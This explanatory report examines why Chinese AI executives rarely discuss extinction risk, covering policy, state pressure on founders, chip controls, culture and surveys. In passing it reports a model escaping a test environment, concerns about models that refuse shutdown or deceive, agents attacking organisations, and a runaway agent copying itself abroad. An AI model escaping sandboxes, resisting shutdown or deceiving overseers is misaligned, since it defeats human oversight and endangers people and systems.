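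The plan behind these targets, "AI Plus", covers six areas, including industry, consumer goods, public services and government. Cowhig's outline of the section on science includes automated research and engineering. The government is promoting AI that does research while a committee under its internet regulator worries about AI that improves itself. A system that designs a better battery does not become more capable by doing so, but research and self-improvement require many of the same skills, and a model that could automate engineering in general could probably do some of the engineering needed to build its successor.

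The armed forces do not seem to favour restraint either. Lee finds little support for it in their published doctrine. They have discussed "intelligentization", the use of AI throughout warfare, for more than a decade, and it became a formal goal in 2019. But in September Sun Lei, China's deputy representative at the United Nations, urged governments to be cautious with military AI and avoid an arms race.

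The two camps do cooperate. In May 2026, according to Reuters, the CAC, the planning commission and the industry ministry issued a joint policy on AI agents. The signatories, which include the bodies responsible for spreading agents through the economy, named "operational loss of control" as a security risk. They told developers to get better at detecting, interrupting and blocking improper behaviour by agents, and at recovering from it. They also said users should know what an agent decides on its own and keep the final say.

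Recent events have given officials more reason to worry. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance against frontier models that escape their test environments and attack real systems. In August, researchers reported that a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, had got around the restrictions of a test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute, so the problem is not limited to American models. However, the August news came from a foreign laboratory, and Wang's reported remarks do not name a Chinese model.

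Brian Tse of Concordia AI says Beijing sees AI as "something closer to electricity or the automobile", very useful and ultimately manageable through regulation. He adds that jumps in capability, the automation of AI development and incidents that served as "warning shots" have made the dangers a higher priority for the government. Gulf News' *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026), an AFP report, cites the example of a small team of programmers in California who said they had used AI to build a self-spreading program that could compromise millions of accounts on WeChat, a Chinese app.

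### Which rules are binding

Companies that offer AI services to the public in China must register them with the CAC and show that their models do not produce forbidden content. Lee also lists security assessments and the labelling of synthetic media among the CAC's responsibilities.

No comparable duty exists for biological or chemical weapons, although Lee notes that the CAC's latest framework covers the biological misuse of AI. Developers therefore have a stronger legal reason to test their models on Tiananmen than on pathogens.

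The rules on loss of control fall somewhere between advice and binding law. Reuters calls the May document on agents a policy in one place and guidelines in another, so its legal force is uncertain. China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for the safety of AI agents, which Tse says would be the first in the world. If the government adopts it, developers will have binding duties where they now have mostly advice.

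A general AI law is further off. Sun Xiaobo, the senior foreign ministry official responsible for AI, told a United Nations meeting in August that China was accelerating research into broader legislation. Research is an early stage, and his remark does not indicate when a bill might follow or whether it would cover runaway systems. For now, the state's position on loss of control appears in documents that companies can largely disregard without breaking the law.

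### What an executive can safely repeat

A Chinese executive who promises "safe, reliable and controllable" AI is using the foreign ministry's words. An executive who called for slower development would contradict a published document that makes development the first priority. If he praised Amodei by name, he would also back a plan that two ministries have criticised and two state newspapers have attacked.

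One can reasonably infer that this discourages executives from supporting a slowdown, although the official texts do not forbid them from doing so. Two remarks fit this inference. Gao Wen, who advises the state on AI, said in Hong Kong in December that "development is paramount", which is close to the Framework's wording. Kevin Xu, who runs a US-based technology hedge fund, told AFP that the two countries have similar safety problems but that in China these "don't get litigated or go viral in public". Neither man gave official pressure as the reason, and Gao may simply believe what he said.

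The reaction to Amodei's plan cannot explain Chinese chief executives' silence, because they were already quiet in 2023, when their American counterparts signed the statement on extinction, three years before the plan. The general priority on development is older, so it could have had some effect.

The official position also leaves executives room to say more than they do. One of them could propose a slowdown that applied equally to both countries, under the United Nations and without chip controls. This would still fit poorly with the "first priority", but it would address both ministries' main complaints. An executive who wanted to take no risk could, without contradicting anyone, quote the Framework on models that refuse to shut down and describe how his own company tests for this.

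Hardly any Chinese executives do even that. The government's position is therefore a good explanation for why none of them has endorsed Amodei's plan, but it doesn't explain well why they say so little about loss of control in general.

### The dialogue with Washington

After Xi's visit in late September, the White House announced that the two governments had agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of advanced AI, and a channel for communicating about incidents. Lee points out that neither side agreed to slow anything down. Trump had written before the talks that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same. This is Trump's account of China's position, but it is consistent with what Chinese officials had published that month.

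Sun Chenghao, a security expert at Tsinghua University, told AFP that both countries were developing a more realistic and shared understanding of the risks. He also said China was concerned that others might use "security" to restrict its technology. An incident channel suits a government with both views because it could help stop a runaway agent from causing a crisis between the two countries, without requiring either to accept limits on what its companies build.

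The next meeting was due by November, but it is unclear whether it took place. At the Hong Kong forum on 2 December, Gong Ke was still asking for a shared definition of an AI accident, which suggests the incident channel was not yet working. Without such a definition, each government can decide for itself whether to tell the other about a model that escaped from a test and did no visible damage.

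## What does a Chinese executive risk by speaking out?

Yaqiu Wang thinks founders stay silent because they have seen what happens to business people who look too independent, and have learned to leave the largest questions about AI to the state. She calls this attitude "I know my place". Her explanation does not depend on any rule about AI.

She argues that founders understand that the state ultimately decides what AI is for, whose values it serves and what limits apply to it, and she quotes the technology analyst Afra Wang: "The companies build. The state then decides what it has been built for." She says founders therefore talk about their products instead. When interviewers ask Wang Xingxing of Unitree why he builds humanoid robots, he always answers that it makes money.

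If she is right, a founder would avoid discussing extinction even if censors had never removed anything about it, because anyone who says that AI could end humanity is also taking a position on what limits the technology needs.

### What the state can withhold

Officials can hurt a company without prosecuting anyone for speech, for example by delaying its product. After ChatGPT appeared, Chinese companies could not freely offer their own chatbots until the authorities cleared the first ones in summer 2023, according to wallstreet-online. A start-up that waits longer for approval than its competitors may lose customers to them.

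The state also influences who gets money and chips. Once Beijing has declared a technology strategic, Wang writes, it uses subsidies, state-backed finance, government purchasing and research funding to move companies, banks and local governments in the same direction. Developers need Beijing's permission to get Nvidia's H200 chips. The authorities can also stop founders from leaving the country or selling their company to a foreigner, as the case of the AI company Manus showed in 2026.

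Officials have ordinary reasons to use these powers, none of which exists to punish speech, so the risk is hard for a founder to judge. If an approval comes late, he can't tell whether the regulator is slow, has found a fault in the model or disliked an interview. The rules on speech are also vague, so he has good reason to avoid saying anything that might break them. He has more to lose than a blogger, because a mistake could harm all his employees and investors.

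Wang also says it is not uncommon for the Chinese authorities to make business executives "disappear", and that they do so more often under Xi. Some return quietly to work, others go to prison, and some die in custody. She gives no figures, so it's hard to estimate how likely this is for the head of an AI company. But a severe and unpredictable punishment can frighten people even if it is rare.

If an executive warned publicly that his model might escape and it later did, the warning could also count against him, because it would show that he knew about the danger. In The Straits Times, Lily Kuo imagined how Beijing would deal with a rogue system, and her scenario included hauling in the people responsible.

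### Jack Ma and the Ant listing

The best-known warning to Chinese founders is the fall of Alibaba's Jack Ma. In October 2020 Ant Group, the payments and lending company he controlled, was about to list its shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong. It expected to raise more than $34 billion, which would have been the largest listing in history. On 24 October Ma told a financial conference in Shanghai that Chinese banks had a "pawnshop" mentality, because they lent only against collateral, and complained that regulators were holding back innovation. Regulators summoned him on 2 November. The next day the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing, two days before trading was due to start.

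Ma stayed out of public view until January 2021, when he spoke to rural teachers by video. That April the market regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) for abusing its market position, and in January 2023 Ma gave up control of Ant. For years he said very little about public affairs, which he had once discussed freely. Wang describes a "five-year disappearance from public view", but this is somewhat overstated, given the 2021 video and Ma's attendance at a meeting Xi held with entrepreneurs in February 2025.

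Regulators may also have stopped the listing because of Ant's lending business. Ant arranged an enormous number of consumer loans, but banks supplied nearly all of the money. On the day they summoned Ma, the regulators also published draft rules that would make online lenders supply at least 30 percent of the money in such joint loans. They had probably thought of these rules before his speech nine days earlier. But the timing made it look as if they had stopped the listing over a few minutes of criticism, and other founders had only that appearance to go by.

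### Manus and the sale to Meta

Manus makes AI agents for tasks such as market research and coding. Its parent company, Butterfly Effect, launched it from Beijing in March 2025 and moved the headquarters to Singapore that July. On 29 December, Meta announced it was buying Manus for about $2 billion.

Chinese regulators began reviewing the deal in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*. In March the planning commission summoned the chief executive, Xiao Hong, and the chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to Beijing, although both were based in Singapore. Officials questioned them about possible violations of foreign investment rules, then told them they could not leave China, according to Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). They could still travel within the country, according to The Standard's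 *China bars Manus co founders from leaving country amid Meta deal review*. Bloomberg and The Standard both rely on the Financial Times, which cited unnamed sources.

A foreign ministry spokesman said he was unaware of the reported exit ban, according to Caixin's *China Says It Has No Information on Reported Exit Ban* (2026). Such bans do not require a criminal charge. Beijing routinely stops people it might investigate from leaving the country, according to Fortune (2026).

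On 27 April the planning commission announced a ban on the purchase and ordered the companies to undo it. Meta had already completed the deal and built the technology into some of its products. Someone briefed on the thinking behind the decision told the Financial Times that it carried "a strong intention to stop follow-on deals". *Meta Thought It Had a $2 Billion Deal for AI Startup Manus* (Small, 2026) reports that the decision alarmed founders and investors who had hoped to avoid interference from both governments by moving to Singapore. But they learned mainly about where to register a company and whom to sell it to.

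Wang published her article in June, when the founders' situation looked worse than it does now. Meta had just cut Manus off from its internal data systems, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). On 1 September Manus announced that it was independent again and that its founders would stay in charge, according to Global Times' *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations*. Boursorama's *La start-up d'IA Manus lève plus de 500 millions de dollars* reports that both founders attended a product launch in Singapore later that month.

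On 8 October Manus announced that it had raised more than $500 million. Lianhe Zaobao's *Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控* put the company's value at $4 billion, double what Meta had paid, and reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the authorities had lifted both exit bans. Chinese investors now dominate its ownership. Manus had withdrawn from the Chinese market before the sale but is now building a team to develop products for China, according to Global Times' *Manus builds China team, pushes for domestic comeback after Meta acquisition unwound*.

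Stefanie Kam, a researcher at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, told Lianhe Zaobao that Manus differs from Ant and the Chinese technology company Didi because Beijing objected to the American buyer, not to Manus's own business. She sees the outcome as less a rebirth than a restructuring that ties the company more closely to Beijing. The affair gives other founders a reason to cooperate as well as a reason to be afraid, since Xiao and Ji lost their freedom to travel for some months but kept their company and found new investors.

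### Who could make executives answer

Fear of the state is more likely to keep an executive quiet when nobody else can force them to speak. American companies face pressure from digital rights groups, trade unions, environmental campaigners and worried parents. Some parents have sued AI companies, claiming that chatbots contributed to their children's suicides, and the companies have to respond in court.

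Wang argues that China has lost most of the organisations that could turn private worries into public pressure. Since Xi came to power in 2012, the government has crushed independent groups, imprisoned human rights lawyers and silenced labour activists. Chinese users still complain online about fraud, bad products or lost jobs, but no independent network of unions, investigative reporters and public-interest lawyers can take up their complaints against the state and the large technology companies.

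Suppose an engineer at a Chinese laboratory believed that its next model was dangerous and that management was ignoring the danger. He would need a journalist willing to investigate a company the country is proud of, an editor willing to print the story, and a lawyer to defend him if he lost his job. American whistleblowers also lack full protection, as former OpenAI employees complained in 2024. But those employees could publish their complaint, and more than a thousand US employees signed an open letter in 2026.

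Li Wenliang, China's most famous whistleblower of recent years, was a doctor in Wuhan. In January 2020 the police reprimanded him for spreading rumours after he warned fellow doctors about a new illness. An official inquiry found the reprimand improper, but by then he had died of Covid-19. His case is in one way closer to a warning about AI than Ma's is, because Li was describing a danger and was not criticising any official. However, the illness was already spreading and embarrassed the local authorities at once, whereas a forecast about future machines does not embarrass anyone in the same way.

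Chinese society is more outspoken than Wang's account may suggest. The AI Now Institute, a US research group, points to Chinese gig workers who have spoken out about gruelling conditions, and to a thriving public discussion of facial recognition in public spaces and housing complexes. According to the Jamestown Foundation, a US think tank, Chinese academics, engineers and commentators increasingly question whether AI will solve the country's economic problems, and the leadership is taking more notice of their concerns. Wang accepts that experts can advise and citizens can complain within limits, but argues that they can't compel the state or a company to respond.

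Even if campaign groups were stronger, they might not take up the risk of extinction from AI. In a KPMG survey of 47 countries that Wang cites, 69 percent of Chinese respondents said that the benefits of AI outweighed the risks, compared with 35 percent of Americans. Wang is cautious about this result because the state censors much criticism of its AI policy. The Human Rights Foundation's statement *Asia-Pacific (China)* (2026) likewise warns against mistaking a lack of visible opposition for consent. The survey may still reflect real enthusiasm, and an executive whose customers like AI has little reason to frighten them about it.

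### The law on foreign NGOs

Many groups that press American companies about AI safety depend on foundation donations. A Chinese group would find it hard to get such money from abroad. Under a law in force since January 2017, a foreign non-governmental organisation (NGO) that wants an office in mainland China must find an officially approved Chinese body to sponsor it and then register with the police. A foreign NGO without an office can run a temporary project only through a Chinese partner, which must file the plans with the police. People and groups in mainland China may not accept funds from a foreign NGO that has done neither. The law also bars foreign NGOs from carrying out or funding political activities.

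The law does not mention AI, but it affects some kinds of safety work more than others. An official body might readily sponsor a project on detecting deception in models. Sponsoring a campaign to slow AI down would be riskier, since the government has made development its first priority and could regard such a campaign as political. Exchanges between foreign and Chinese universities, or between research institutes in science and engineering, come under separate rules. These differences may be one reason Chinese safety work has developed in laboratories, universities and consultancies rather than in campaign groups.

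It is unclear how strictly the police apply the law to AI safety. A foundation may also decide not to try because the paperwork is slow or its lawyers are nervous. Such decisions leave no public record, so the law plausibly affects Chinese safety groups, but the effect is hard to measure.

### What people say about their own caution

Direct testimony from people in the industry is rare. The clearest example is in *China hat keine Zeit für KI-Panik*, an article by the reporter Liza Lin (2026) on China's reaction to the American warnings. Lin writes that a Chinese AI software entrepreneur asked to remain anonymous because the subject was sensitive. He evidently thought that speaking under his own name could harm him.

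His request doesn't show what he was afraid of. In late September 2026 the American warnings were linked to chip controls and Xi's visit to Washington, so the subject would have been delicate even for someone with no opinion about extinction. He may also have been thinking of his investors or customers. Others in China have criticised the Americans under their own names. In the same article, Kwan Yee Ng, an analyst at Concordia AI, says Amodei's proposal looks hypocritical from a Chinese perspective because the export controls he supports already hold China back. Several founders also gave CNBC their names when they dismissed the warnings that month.

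Liu Shengyu, the DeepSeek engineer who cut short a remark about communism for fear of the censors, showed little caution in the rest of his blog post. As of 18 September, DeepSeek had neither defended him publicly nor asked him to remove the post, according to ChinaTalk.

Liu's employer tolerated his gloomy talk about AI, which suggests that such talk does not automatically get a Chinese engineer into trouble. But Liu also compared Anthropic permanently controlling the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies, and he praised DeepSeek for making its models open. Criticizing DeepSeek in the same terms would be a much harder test of his employer's tolerance.

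### Does the argument hold for AI risk?

Ma got into trouble after criticising financial regulators, and Xiao and Ji, the founders of Manus, after trying to sell their company to an American one. None of the reports on the Manus case mentions any public criticism by the founders. Neither case was a punishment for warning about AI. They show that the state can humble the country's most famous entrepreneur and confine the heads of an AI company, but leave open whether it would do either to an executive for predicting extinction.

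Wang could reply that if founders don't know exactly what Ma did wrong, fear will lead them to avoid anything that resembles it, including advising the state on how to regulate their industry. This is reasonable, but it makes the argument hard to disprove, because the punishment of any business person could then explain silence about any subject.

Executives' public statements are one way to gauge the risk of speaking out. In September 2026 Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, told reporters in Shanghai that Chinese developers might be unable to perceive the kind of risk that American companies can feel. He thought they might need to speed up until they could feel it too, while balancing development against risk, according to The Standard's *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet*. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng co-authored a recent paper that calls the behaviour of AI agents potentially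 "untrustworthy", according to Mint's *AI race*.

Chinese companies also talk about larger aims than making money. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, a US think tank, points out that DeepSeek and Moonshot both name artificial general intelligence as their goal, and that other Chinese laboratories discuss recursive self-improvement on earnings calls. Wang's description of founders who stick to their products therefore fits Unitree better than it fits the leading model developers.

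No executive asks the government to change its policy in any of these statements. Xu's conclusion that developers may need to speed up is even in line with that policy. Learned caution could well explain why Chinese executives don't make demands of their government as Amodei does of Congress. It explains less well why so few of them describe the danger at all, since Xu raised the subject in front of reporters and no penalty has been reported.

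The timing gives little extra support to the argument that Ma's punishment silenced executives. If it did, they should have warned about catastrophic AI more often before November 2020 than afterwards. Ma himself was optimistic about AI when he disagreed with Musk on stage in 2019. But comparing the two periods is a poor test, because before ChatGPT most executives outside a few American laboratories had little reason to discuss the subject.

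None of the reporting on the Chinese companies' silence describes the kinds of cases that would be better evidence. One would be a leaked order telling AI companies not to talk about extinction; hundreds of directives to the video platform LeTV have leaked before. Another would be an executive whom the authorities punished soon after he warned about extinction, when he had no other dispute with them. A third would be a founder who moved abroad and described what he had been afraid to say at home.

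A leaked private conversation would also help if it showed an executive alarmed about something he played down in public. A transcript of a closed meeting between Liang and investors leaked in 2026. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, cites it as evidence that Liang is devoted to building artificial general intelligence, and mentions no private fear of the result. But a founder who is raising money wants to sound confident, so he would probably not voice such a fear to investors.

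Share prospectuses might be more revealing, because companies must disclose serious risks in them. Anthropic mentioned existential dangers in its own, according to Mint. Z.ai and MiniMax also had to describe their risks to investors when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, so comparing the three documents would show how Chinese companies treat loss of control when the law requires disclosure.

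## Would Chinese executives debate extinction if they were free to?

Chinese executives may stay quiet about extinction because they have learned to be wary of the state, but they may also doubt the danger or have more urgent problems. Apple's Tim Cook and Amazon's Andy Jassy have said little about it too, and they don't face state censorship. If reasons other than fear of the state explain the Chinese silence, freedom of speech would change less than Americans might expect.

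### A problem for later, or for the Americans

Eric Xu of Huawei suggested in September 2026 that Chinese developers might not yet be able to feel the risks that worry Americans. His reason, The Standard reports, was that US companies have "massive computing power", so perhaps only they know how capable their models have become. Lin writes that this view is widespread in the industry. The engineers and AI safety specialists she spoke to knew about the existential risks but regarded loss of control as an American problem for now. An Oxford researcher also accepts Xu's premise, according to *‘Speed up their pace’* (Stan, 2026).

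Amodei thinks the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about control, which lends Xu some support. A company that trails by half a year or more may likewise have seen less of the behaviour that alarmed Anthropic and OpenAI.

Many Chinese researchers also expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to arrive by a slower route. Zilan Qian, whom Thompson quotes, says they think human-level intelligence will require interaction with the physical world, while Americans imagine software rapidly improving software. Robots take time to build and test, so this route would give people more warning. Qian suspects that each country's expectations reflect its resources. The US has plenty of chips, while China has a strong robotics supply chain but too few chips.

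Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute adds that Chinese laboratories see themselves as "fast followers". They think the Americans are working on the hard problems of security and alignment (getting AI to do what people intend), and that they can build on this work later. That plan depends on American companies publishing what they learn, and on the methods still working in open-weight models, whose users can remove the safeguards.

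But Chinese developers don't always talk as if they were far behind. In June 2026 Musk predicted that China would not match Anthropic's Fable model until early 2027. Tang Jie of Z.ai replied, "Won't take that long," according to Hindustan Times' *The Brains Who Powered China’s Surprising AI Leap*. Z.ai has also said that its GLM-5.3 matches Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cybersecurity. Even if that claim is partly a boast, Z.ai can't easily advertise its model's skill at breaking into computers while treating the danger of a runaway agent as remote, because much of that danger comes from the same skill.

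Problems with AI models have already appeared in real use as well as in tests such as Kimi K3's. According to a Forbes report cited by NDTV Profit, a Chinese-speaking hacker used AI agents, including DeepSeek and Kimi models, to attack as many as 100 organisations.

Altman was already warning about superhuman AI in 2015, when no company was close to building it, so being seven months behind the Americans does not prevent a Chinese founder from discussing the danger. Xu's conclusion that developers may need to speed up also suits Huawei, the main domestic supplier of the equipment they would need. He said the same day that Huawei could not make enough of it.

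### Catching up with fewer chips

China's smaller laboratories would struggle to slow down even if they wanted to. DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai make no profit and must keep releasing new models to raise the money they need to operate, according to Mint's *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. For such companies "stalling out is an existential risk", says Ivan Su of Morningstar, a financial firm, meaning a risk to the company. Investors were still putting in large sums in September, when Moonshot closed a funding round at a valuation of about $50 billion and DeepSeek was close to raising $12 billion.

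Two months later, new American rules made catching up harder. After the United States restricted chip sales to China in 2022, many Chinese companies rented computing power from data centres abroad, especially in Southeast Asia. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that these rentals provide nearly a quarter of China's computing power for AI, and smuggled chips another fifth.

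On 16 November 2026, after a scandal at Nvidia, the US Commerce Department moved to close the route. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that will give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to get one. The limit is far below what it takes to train a frontier model. It equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

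The largest companies have stockpiles of chips to limit the disruption, but even Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that training of its Hunyuan models would slow. DeepSeek has been training its next flagship model on Huawei's chips, according to unnamed sources cited in Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*.

Bob Chen, a venture capitalist in Shanghai, described developers as "worried" but not yet depressed, and called the measures a "total lockdown" in the short term. *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that industry insiders widely shared his post "China's AI Models Face Their Darkest Hour" before it disappeared. It is unclear who removed it. Companies that build AI into their own products have been much less affected, and Jia Zijian, who runs an education technology firm, said the effect on businesses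 like his had been minimal.

The controls have probably made American warnings harder for Chinese companies to accept. In September Amodei asked the US government to curb Chinese companies' remote use of data centres, and in November it did. The scandal at Nvidia was the more immediate cause of the curbs, but a founder who has just lost his computing power may not distinguish between the scandal and Amodei's request.

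Chinese experts also expect that if American politicians slow down their own companies, they will force China to slow down too, so that nobody can accuse them of handing China a victory. Hindustan Times' *China fears being caught in the crossfire of American politics* reports this view from Beijing and Shanghai. Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, cites a source at a leading Chinese laboratory who told Nikkei Asia that developers feared Washington would restrict or ban their open models. A Chinese founder who warned that AI could escape human control would give American lawmakers another argument for such a ban, so founders have a strong reason to stay silent that comes from Washington rather than Beijing.

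The need to catch up still explains opposition to a slowdown better than it explains silence about the danger. OpenAI and Anthropic are in an expensive race too, and their leaders talk about catastrophe constantly. Anthropic's listing showed that warnings don't always scare investors away. One might even expect a company in second place to welcome the leader's offer to slow down. The November rule came too late to explain why Chinese executives were already quiet in 2023, although the 2022 controls might have contributed.

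### Selling useful tools

Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told CNN that US companies tend to push the boundaries of AI, while Chinese companies may focus more on making it productive and commercial. The Bulgarian news site Actualno carried his remarks and those of Poe Zhao, who writes a newsletter on Chinese technology. Zhao says most Chinese people first encounter AI as a cheap product and only later as a subject of debate, so they judge it by what it does for them.

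Chinese AI companies struggle to make money at home, which leaves them little time for anything else. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) finds that text and general-assistant services earn little in China, so laboratories increasingly depend on customers abroad. It also finds that the laboratories define AGI as a system "smart enough to do human work" rather than a conscious or godlike one. Someone who imagines AGI as an excellent employee will ask what it costs and whom it replaces. Perhaps that is why Chen Deli of DeepSeek, in his warning at Wuzhen, went straight from describing a superior intelligence to discussing unemployment.

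But a system that can do human work can also do the work of an AI researcher, which is how recursive self-improvement begins. Thompson reports that Chinese researchers are publishing more papers on what they call "L5" AI, which could govern its own improvement without people. Commercial focus may explain why Alibaba and Tencent are silent on existential risk, as it does for Amazon. That explanation is less convincing for DeepSeek and Moonshot, which say their goal is AGI.

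DeepSeek offers a rough test of this explanation. According to Asia Society, it is partly state-owned, has no conventional business model and relies on its standing as a national champion. If the need to please customers keeps companies quiet, DeepSeek's staff should speak more freely than others, and two of them have, Chen Deli at Wuzhen and Liu Shengyu in his blog post. But the company's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, still says very little, so this is limited evidence for the explanation. Partial state ownership hasn't silenced DeepSeek's staff, though one might expect it to make them more careful.

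### Who is asking

Many in China considered Amodei's call for a slowdown self-serving, according to Lin, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI called it hypocritical from a Chinese perspective. The order of his demands gives these criticisms some support. Amodei wants tighter export controls now and an agreement with China later, to the extent that it can be verified, so Chinese companies would lose access to chips before knowing what they might get in return.

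The DeepSeek engineer whom Nikkei quoted as distrusting Anthropic and OpenAI seems to have been Liu Shengyu, writing publicly on WeChat. ABC Color's *Un ingeniero de la china DeepSeek alerta contra la concentración* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, attributes the same complaint to him. Liu wants the most advanced AI to be open and cheap for everyone. If a few companies control it, he expects social mobility to decline and the future to resemble Cyberpunk 2077, a dystopian video game. He says DeepSeek's commitment to open models is one reason he stays there.

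Liu therefore worries about where AI is heading, but he worries most about who will own it. On this view, a slowdown designed by the leading American companies could make things worse by preserving their lead.

None of this settles whether an AI system could escape control, since a self-interested person can still be right about a danger. The 2023 statement on extinction also makes distrust a less satisfying explanation. It did not mention China or export controls. Chinese signatories had grounds for suspicion, because Washington had imposed its first major chip controls seven months earlier, but Zeng Yi and Zhang Ya-Qin signed anyway. Distrust alone need not have stopped the head of a Chinese AI company from signing too.

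### The power to pull the plug

Some people in China find it hard to imagine a machine that the state could not stop. According to a Russian-language summary by Minval, a woman interviewed for Lily Kuo's report asked how anyone could persuade the Party that something living in a computer was a threat, when the authorities can cut off a city's electricity or take away people's phones. NDTV notes that the government locked down entire cities and tracked millions of residents during the pandemic.

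Some members of the public share this confidence. A 22-year-old business student in Beijing told CNN that the government was "absolutely capable" of managing AI's risks. In The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?*, some parents say they let their children use AI toys because they trust the state to control what the models produce.

An executive who thinks this way doesn't need to alarm the public, because he can take a problem to the regulator. Poe Zhao says much of China's AI governance happens out of public view, through technical standards, security assessments and official filings.

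But the state can only switch off machines it can find and reach. An agent that had copied itself to computers abroad would survive a blackout in China, and people all over the world already run Chinese open-weight models on their own machines. Beijing could not switch off a runaway American model either. Officials would also have to notice the problem in time, which would be hard with the deceptive models their own Framework describes.

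The pandemic is a mixed precedent. Lockdowns held the virus back for almost three years, but the more contagious Omicron variant overwhelmed the system, and the government abandoned the policy in December 2022. Some officials are less confident than the student in Beijing. Chan reports that one at the CAC has warned of "extreme loss of control".

### Technology as a companion

Liang Fan, who leads work on AI safety at Concordia AI, gave The New York Times a cultural explanation. She said Chinese culture stresses the unity of heaven and humanity and regards people as part of nature. In this view, everything comes from nature, including AI, so people see technology as a companion to live alongside rather than a destructive force, and stories like *Frankenstein* seem foreign.

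Two American observers attribute the difference to how people in the West think about AI. Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk told Thompson that Western AI developers grew up on science fiction such as Iain M. Banks's novels and believe they are creating the future they read about. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment says Americans judge each new incident or breakthrough by whether it means AGI is close. He says China's leaders look at the same evidence without that conclusion already in mind.

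The cultural account does not easily explain why the scientists Zeng Yi, Andrew Yao and Huang Tiejun have warned about AI, since they belong to the same culture as the silent executives. China's best-known science fiction novel, Liu Cixin's *The Three-Body Problem*, is about a more advanced civilisation that threatens humanity's survival, and it has been hugely popular in China. Schneider's example also counts against the cultural account. Banks mostly imagined a utopia that benevolent machines help to run, so his books might explain why Americans want to build superhuman AI, but hardly why they fear it.

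A narrower version of the argument, about companies rather than civilisations, is more persuasive. OpenAI and Anthropic began partly because their founders feared AI, and both attracted employees who wanted to argue about it. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai don't seem to have started that way. When the American AI researcher Nathan Lambert visited Chinese laboratories in 2026, questions about long-term risk met with "simple confusion", according to a summary by bayesiansapien (2026). This may be because the people he met had never taken part in that debate.

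### What the surveys measure

In polls, the Chinese public is far more enthusiastic about AI than the American public, and KPMG's result on benefits and risks (69 percent in China against 35 percent in the US) is typical. Earlier in 2026, Ipsos found that 83 percent of people in China and 33 percent in the US considered products and services that use AI exciting, Actualno reports. The gap already existed in 2022, when 78 percent of Chinese respondents and 35 percent of Americans in an Ipsos survey saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI.

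A survey by the consultancy Edelman found that 86 percent of respondents in China trusted their government to do what is right, compared with 39 percent in the US. This fits the idea that people in China expect the state to deal with dangerous AI, but the question was not about AI.

None of these questions mentions extinction. Amodei is excited about AI and also thinks it could end in catastrophe, so we can't judge from people's excitement whether they fear catastrophe.

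An older survey did cover extinction. On 18–20 April 2024, two researchers affiliated with Peking University questioned 510 students at Tsinghua and 518 at Peking University, the country's two leading universities. Seventeen percent agreed that AI might threaten the existence of the human race, and 64 percent disagreed. The students ranked AI with the wrong goals last among possible causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics.

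Despite their enthusiasm, 85 percent of the students wanted the Chinese government to regulate AI, and half thought it would eventually become more intelligent than people. Some 35 percent supported a worldwide pause of at least six months in developing large AI systems, while 43 percent opposed one. In a US poll by YouGov, 58 to 61 percent supported a pause, depending on the wording. The comparison is rough, because YouGov asked ordinary adults soon after the 2023 open letter, while the Chinese researchers asked elite students a year later. The students answered two years before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so their views may have changed since.

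Censorship makes all the Chinese figures harder to interpret because some respondents may hide their opinions. The researchers paid the students through their WeChat accounts, for instance, and a nervous student might have wondered who else could see the answers. Such concealment affects questions about trust in the government most and questions about whether a product is exciting least.

Filtered news can also shape the opinions people honestly hold. According to The New York Times, censors have deleted posts about crashes involving self-driving cars, and state media have compared taxi drivers' fears for their jobs to the Luddites' resistance to machines. Someone who has seen few reports of these problems may be sincerely optimistic about AI and would give the same answer anonymously. This matters less for executives, who can read the American warnings in English.

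The students did show some candour. When asked which AI risk concerned them most, they chose surveillance most often, even though that subject had got the law professor Lao Dongyan into trouble. Existential risk was the second most common choice. The students apparently thought extinction by AI unlikely but serious.

Researchers can use a list experiment to reduce the effect of fear on survey answers. They give half the respondents a list of harmless statements and the other half the same list plus a sensitive one. Respondents say only how many statements they agree with, so nobody can tell what any individual thinks, but the difference between the two groups' averages shows how many people share the sensitive opinion. A list experiment asking Chinese engineers about AI extinction would be more useful than another poll about excitement.

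### What would tell the explanations apart

The explanations lead to different expectations about what various groups of people would say. The table gives the simplest version of each.

| Explanation | Executives in China | Professors in China | Anonymous or private interviews | Chinese researchers at US companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of punishment | Silent or close to the official line | Careful, but somewhat freer | More alarmed than in public | More outspoken than people in China |
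| Danger seems distant | Calm until their own models misbehave | Interested in long-term risks | Calm, as in public | As worried as their US colleagues |
| Need to catch up | Against a slowdown and wary of alarming investors | Freer to warn | Some worry, but no wish to stop | As worried as their US colleagues |
| Commercial focus | Quiet, except perhaps at AGI laboratories | Freer to warn | Mostly concerned with customers and costs | Depends on the employer |
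| Distrust of US motives | Hostile to Amodei's plan, open to a fairer one | The same | As suspicious as in public | Divided |
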